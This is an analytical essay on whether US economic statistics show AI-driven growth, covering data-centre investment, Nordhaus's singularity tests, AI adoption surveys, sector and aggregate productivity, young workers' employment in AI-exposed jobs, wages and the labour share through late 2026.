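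Carpinelli and colleagues think revenue from AI data centres could soon add as much to GDP as building them does. They calculate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it would pay for itself in less than a year.

That calculation assumes that customers rent every rack all year at published prices. Total revenue suggests a slower payback. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned about $350 billion from their clouds in the year to autumn 2025. If that was 20% to 30% more than the year before, their cloud revenue rose by between $60 billion and $80 billion, while their capex was almost $290 billion. Some new data centres were not yet open and others served the companies' own products, so the true payback time is between these two estimates.

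### How much a building boom should change a forecast

The US has had large building booms without very fast growth. Wachter and Wachter consider its railway expansion the closest precedent for AI. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. The railways were useful, but GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or by about 1.7% a year, a rate that would look ordinary today.

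Firms would probably be building data centres on a large scale whether AI was about to transform the economy or was only a profitable new product. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI-driven growth above 5% a year at 20%. They think a building boom like today's had a 90% chance of happening if such growth is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. Seeing the boom should raise their estimate only to 27%. Higher earnings at firms that use AI would be stronger evidence, because data-centre builders can spend $800 billion before their customers have gained anything.

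## Which economic statistics would show a transition

Data-centre spending reflects what firms expect from AI. If AI meets those expectations, the effects have to appear in statistics on output, work and pay. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) worked out how these statistics should move if the economy were nearing a "singularity", which he defines as a point after which growth accelerates sharply. He concluded that it was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, but newer figures are available for most of his tests.

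### Nordhaus's tests

The tests depend on how easily firms can replace workers with capital, such as computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. In a standard model,

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (capital / labour)^((s − 1) / s).

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and workers receive 60%, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, s, is 2, meaning machines easily replace people, capital's share rises to 68%. If s is 1, the share stays at 40%. If s is ½, the share falls to 6%, because machines are worth little without enough people to run them.

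Capital's share matters for growth because, leaving aside other improvements in technology,

output growth = capital's share × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in labour.

If capital grows by 10% a year and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by 4% a year when capital's share of income is 40%, and by 6.8% when it is 68%. Faster growth provides more income to invest in machines, and if machines also keep getting cheaper, growth can continue to accelerate. Wages should accelerate too, but when s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 2, they grow half as fast as output per worker. With output growing by 6.8% a year, wages would rise by 3.4% a year even as workers' share of income shrank.

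*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of Nordhaus's tests. The last column adds recent US evidence:

| Statistic | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowing | 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but about a century away | About 47% |
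| Prices of capital goods | Fall fast | Falling slowly, except for computers | AI chips cheaper for their power; building materials dearer |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly | Investment flat as a share of GDP since 2018 |
| Information technology's share of capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but over a century away | AI investment growing very fast |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

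Productivity growth has improved since Nordhaus wrote, but only to an ordinary rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, and growth from 1995 to 2005 was faster than both.

Capital's share is rising at about the pace Nordhaus found. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that workers received 63.9% of output in early 2000 and 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Their share fell by an average of 0.42 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach zero in another 125 years. (The figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 publication, and later revisions may have changed it.) The share also fell by a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026, which would bring it to zero in 26 years, but two quarters are too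 short a period to extrapolate from.

Straight-line extrapolation is a weak test for acceleration. If s is 2 and capital per worker grows by 5% a year, capital's share takes about 95 years to rise from 47% to 90%. At 30% a year, it takes about 18 years. Nordhaus's timeline of a century therefore depends on capital continuing to grow slowly. One commenter on the forum post objects that he relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. The same discussion includes an argument in his favor, that periods of slow growth tend to persist.

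The test of capital relative to output could fail even during a real transition. In the long run,

capital / output = investment share of GDP / (growth rate + depreciation rate).

With investment at 18% of GDP, growth of 2% and depreciation of 7%, capital is worth twice yearly output. If firms switch to chips that wear out quickly and average depreciation rises to 8%, the ratio falls to 1.8, even though the economy has far more computing power. Information technology's share of capital is a better sign of a transition than this ratio, and it has probably risen faster than Nordhaus expected. But because chips wear out quickly, AI makes up a smaller share of the capital stock than of new investment.

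### Capability, cost and adoption

Nordhaus's statistics cover the whole economy, so they may move late. Soto and colleagues at the Fed propose indicators that follow the order in which earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, affected the economy. First the technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and employment change.

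METR's time horizon is one measure of AI capability. METR records how long human experts take to do various tasks, then estimates the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In mid-2026 this horizon was doubling every several months. The tasks are in software engineering and machine learning, which AI companies are automating first, so the horizon could keep doubling while AI remained poor at most other work. Many employers would also need AI to succeed far more than half the time. Even an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step process without an error only 35% of the time.

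Whether firms use a capable model depends on the cost of fitting it into their own systems, which nobody can observe directly, and the cost of running it. The price of AI chips relative to their performance has fallen steeply, but memory is a growing constraint, so Soto and colleagues also follow the export prices of Korean chip makers. The price per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, is a poor guide to the cost of a task. A new model that costs twice as much per token but needs only a third as many tokens does the same task for a third less. In a transition, the cost of completing and checking a task with AI would fall below a worker's pay for it in many occupations.

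The main official measure of AI adoption is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to early October.

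Changes in the question make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function instead. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order required federal agencies to use that name for AI. A sudden change in adoption after that date might only mean that the new wording confused people.

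A firm that uses AI once a fortnight counts as much in this survey as one that depends on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring intensity. Its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. If everyone in a firm did the same and got 30% more done in those hours, productivity would rise by about 1%. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

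### Productivity in the sectors most exposed to AI

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. AI should raise it first in industries where AI can do many of the tasks. Soto and colleagues put information, finance, and professional and business services in this group, and construction, utilities, hospitality and transport in the group least exposed to AI.

Productivity grows faster in the exposed industries, but it also did before generative AI. If productivity used to grow by 3% a year in the exposed group and 1% in the other, the same two-point gap today would not be evidence of an AI effect. A four-point gap would suggest one, though layoffs at technology firms that had hired too many people could also produce that gap for a year or two. As of July 2026, Soto and colleagues found that trends in all the groups had stayed about the same.

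In experiments, AI consistently makes people faster at particular tasks. But if a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part, the programmer's total output rises by only about 18%. If the firm's testers can't check the extra code, the firm gains nothing until it hires more testers or changes how it tests.

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity at companies outside finance was 5.0% higher than a year earlier, while in manufacturing it was 0.1% lower. The 5.0% rise looks like a boom, but it doesn't show that the users of AI have become more productive, because large profits at the companies that sell AI equipment may account for much of it. The government estimates the output of companies outside finance by adding up the income they generate, and their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the same year.

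### When one sector's productivity doubles

A productivity gain in one sector can have very different effects on the whole economy, depending on what happens to prices. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an output of 100, and one sector employs ten of those workers and produces 10. AI then doubles what each of the ten can make.

If the sector can sell twice as much at the old price, for example by exporting it, its output rises from 10 to 20 and the economy grows by 10%. The sector then makes up 18% of the economy, so a second doubling would grow the economy by 18%.

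If the price halves and customers buy twice as much, they spend the same amount as before and the sector stays at 10% of the economy. Statistical agencies update each sector's weight as prices change, so if the price falls gradually, they record growth of about 7%.

If demand for the product doesn't grow, five of the ten workers can meet it. The other five add 5 units of output if they find equally productive work elsewhere, and nothing if they stay unemployed.

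| What happens after productivity doubles | Growth from the first doubling | Sector's share afterwards | Growth from a second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price holds and sales double | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| The price halves and sales double | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| The price halves, sales stay the same and spare workers find jobs | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| The price halves, sales stay the same and spare workers stay idle | 0% | 5% | 0% |

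The first doubling, spread over ten years, adds between zero and one percentage point to annual growth. Growth accelerates only in the first row, where the improving sector takes up a growing share of the economy. Nordhaus makes the same point in terms of capital's share. Falling prices for services that AI can perform would also show that the gains are real, but if spending on those services shrank too, each further doubling would add less to growth. In August 2026, the Minneapolis Fed thought AI might lower inflation but saw no evidence of it yet.

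### Productivity in the whole economy

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to data the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 8 December. The bureau first estimated 3.6%, and most of the revision came from new data on output. An annual rate multiplies a quarter's growth by about four, so a 0.3% error in output changes the annual rate by more than one percentage point. Growth over the past year, at 2.4%, is more reliable.

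Factors other than AI could explain a rate of 2.4%. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Adoption data support him for the early years, since only 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, when the faster growth was already under way.

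Productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to technology. When demand picks up, firms get more output from their existing staff before hiring more. Average output per hour also rises when low-paid jobs disappear. If half the workers in an economy produce $100 an hour and half produce $40, the average is $70. If a fifth of the second group lose their jobs, the average rises to about $73, although no worker produces more per hour than before.

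### What GDP can miss

Productivity statistics could also be too low, because they depend on GDP, which counts what people pay for. If someone fills in a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200, they get the same service, but measured spending falls by $200. If they then spend the $200 on restaurant meals, GDP stays the same but doesn't include the chatbot's help.

Cheaper services cause a similar problem. In many service industries, statisticians estimate output by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose AI lets translators halve their prices, and customers then order twice as many pages. Revenue doesn't change, so measured output doubles if the index records the lower price, but stays the same if the index covers only translators who still charge the old price. With such an index, the 7% growth in the second row of the table above would appear as zero.

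Improvements in quality are even harder to measure. A legal contract that an AI has checked against every relevant court decision may cost the same as one that nobody has checked, and a price index will usually treat them as the same product. AI's benefits also spread across the industries that buy it as an input, so statisticians may record a gain in banking or retail without seeing that it came from AI.

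Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe another reason for delay, which they call the productivity J-curve. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain staff, organise their data and redesign how they work. These changes are an investment because they pay off later, but most of that investment is intangible, and national accounts miss much of it.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. In the first year of using AI, ten of them stop making the product and redesign the firm's processes, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although everyone is as busy as before, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. Two years later the redesign is complete, all 100 workers are back at their old jobs, and they produce 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 28% from its low point, but the true gain is 15%,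 so the statistics understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

Because of the J-curve, productivity could be flat whether AI is working or useless. But if the share of working time spent reorganising for AI rose from zero to 2% over four years, it would lower measured growth by only half a percentage point a year. That could hide a moderate improvement, but not growth of 10%. Errors in measuring prices could not easily hide such growth either. Statisticians would measure 10% growth as 2% only if they missed price falls of about 8% a year, averaged over everything the economy produces.

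### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could affect hiring well before it affects total output, because a firm can stop recruiting junior staff as soon as it believes AI will do their work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American firms. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

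The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Software development and customer service are among the occupations with many such tasks. The researchers then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across the whole sample, employment grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

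The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, while departures have changed little. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practical know-how.

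The headline figure of 19% is not directly comparable with the 13% that made the study well known in 2025. The earlier figure came from a model that allowed for changes in hiring at each firm, so that one shrinking firm with many AI-exposed jobs would not distort the result. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, reports that estimates of this kind still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to modelling choices.

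Higher interest rates are a common alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, since they discourage firms from expanding. In their reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. They later added that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The Fed's policy rate had peaked, but the 30-year real yield was higher in May 2026 than in October 2023. Their better evidence is that the gap remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

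Education is a bigger problem, because the gap shrinks when the researchers compare only occupations with similar levels of schooling. Young graduates may be struggling for some reason unrelated to AI, and exposed jobs happen to employ many of them. But if AI is the reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Payroll data alone can't show which explanation is right. Exposed and unexposed jobs were also on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, though by November 2022 the gap had returned to about its earlier level.

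National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to examine June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The rate is almost two percentage points higher when it includes people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

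Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer and becomes a waiter lowers employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. Unemployment among recent graduates is 5.2%, and 42.5% of those with jobs are in work that doesn't usually require a degree, according to the latest New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). But that share was already around 40% before ChatGPT, so there has been no large shift of graduates into such jobs. The household survey is also much smaller than the ADP sample, so it could easily miss a moderate effect on a narrow age group.

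Even a 19% shortfall is small for the economy as a whole. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3% of all employment, it would amount to about 0.6% of jobs, and many of the people affected would find other work. In a transition, the shortfall should spread to older workers, and firms should start laying people off as well as hiring fewer. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. However, the survey counts a firm with 10,000 employees the same as one with five, so large cuts at a few big companies would barely change these percentages.

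The headline figures in a jobs report can be misleading, as they were in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But hotels, restaurants and leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and these industries are among the least exposed to AI. Unemployment fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One economist Rainey quotes thinks firms can't find more workers. If so, wages should be rising quickly, but hourly pay rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

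### Wages and the labour share

In theory, AI could raise or lower wages. In Nordhaus's model, wage growth accelerates because people remain useful alongside the machines. But if AI can do everything a worker does, nobody will pay the worker more than the AI costs, and wages in that occupation will fall as AI gets cheaper. The difference in pay growth between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't is therefore a more useful indicator than average pay growth. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found little effect on base pay up to June 2026, though they had no data on bonuses or shares.

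Average wages can also rise because of job losses. A firm with ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000 pays $75,000 on average. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $83,000, although nobody has had a raise.

The broadest measure of pay, which includes benefits, rose by 0.7% in real terms over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. When pay grows more slowly than productivity, the labour share falls. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

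Theory predicts that the labour share will fall if AI replaces workers, but most of the fall in the US came too early for AI to have caused it. The US share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The usual explanations include weaker unions, less competition between firms and the move of factory work abroad. Prices have also risen faster than wages at times since 2021.

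Building data centres can lower the labour share even if AI replaces no workers. The official measure counts all the income that equipment earns, including the part that only covers depreciation and so makes no one richer. If servers lose a quarter of their value each year, another $1 trillion of them would have to earn $250 billion a year just to cover that loss. The business sector produces roughly $24 trillion a year, so this alone would lower the labour share by about half a percentage point.

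### Telling AI-driven growth from a boom

The indicators differ in how much they can prove:

| Indicator | Latest US reading | What a transition would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and cost | Time horizon doubling every several months (mid-2026) | AI does long tasks reliably in most occupations, for less than a worker's pay | Labs may focus on the kinds of task that tests measure |
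| Adoption | 24.6% of firms (early October 2026) | Most firms use AI for many hours a week | New survey wording; AI features in ordinary software |
| Sector productivity | No widening gap between exposed and other sectors (July 2026) | The gap widens for several years | Layoffs after too much hiring; errors in price indexes |
| Aggregate productivity | Up 2.4% in a year (third quarter of 2026) | Growth well above 3% for years | Recovering demand; loss of low-paid jobs |
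| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% shortfall (June 2026) | The shortfall spreads to older workers | Weak demand for graduates; high interest rates |
| Real wages | Up 0.7% in a year (third quarter of 2026) | Pay in exposed jobs diverges from other pay | Inflation; changes in who has a job |
| Labour share | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | A rapid fall while productivity accelerates | Less competition; inflation; faster wear of equipment |

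AI capability, AI adoption and the hiring of young workers are early signs of a transition, but all three can change a great deal without growth speeding up. This could happen if AI replaced junior staff but saved firms little money. Faster productivity growth would confirm a transition, because growth in living standards depends on it. Wages and the labour share mainly show who receives the gains. If the labour share fell without faster productivity growth, income would be moving from workers to owners while the economy grew no faster than before.

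An ordinary boom also raises output, but largely by putting more people to work. If output grows by 5%, hours might grow by 3% and productivity by 2%. Firms compete for staff, young people find jobs more easily, and wages and prices rise in most industries. If AI caused the same growth, most of it would come from productivity, industries exposed to AI would grow faster than the rest, and their prices would fall relative to those of other industries. Growth would also continue after data-centre investment stopped rising, unlike in a building boom.

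Business output grew by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked grew by 0.2%. Output growing this much faster than hours looks more like AI-driven growth than a cyclical boom, but a shrinking labour force would also hold down hours, and the growth rate is ordinary. The other two signs of AI-driven growth, a widening gap between sectors and falling prices in the sectors exposed to AI, are missing.

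Economic statistics could confirm a large transition sooner than a small one. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points. To be reasonably sure that the trend has risen, economists would want the average increase to be at least twice its standard error, which is 1.5 points divided by the square root of the number of years. An acceleration of 1.5 points would take about four years to confirm. The half-point that executives expect from AI would take 36 years, so only data on individual sectors and firms could reveal it in time to be useful. If growth jumped by eight points, as in the more extreme forecasts, a single year would be enough.
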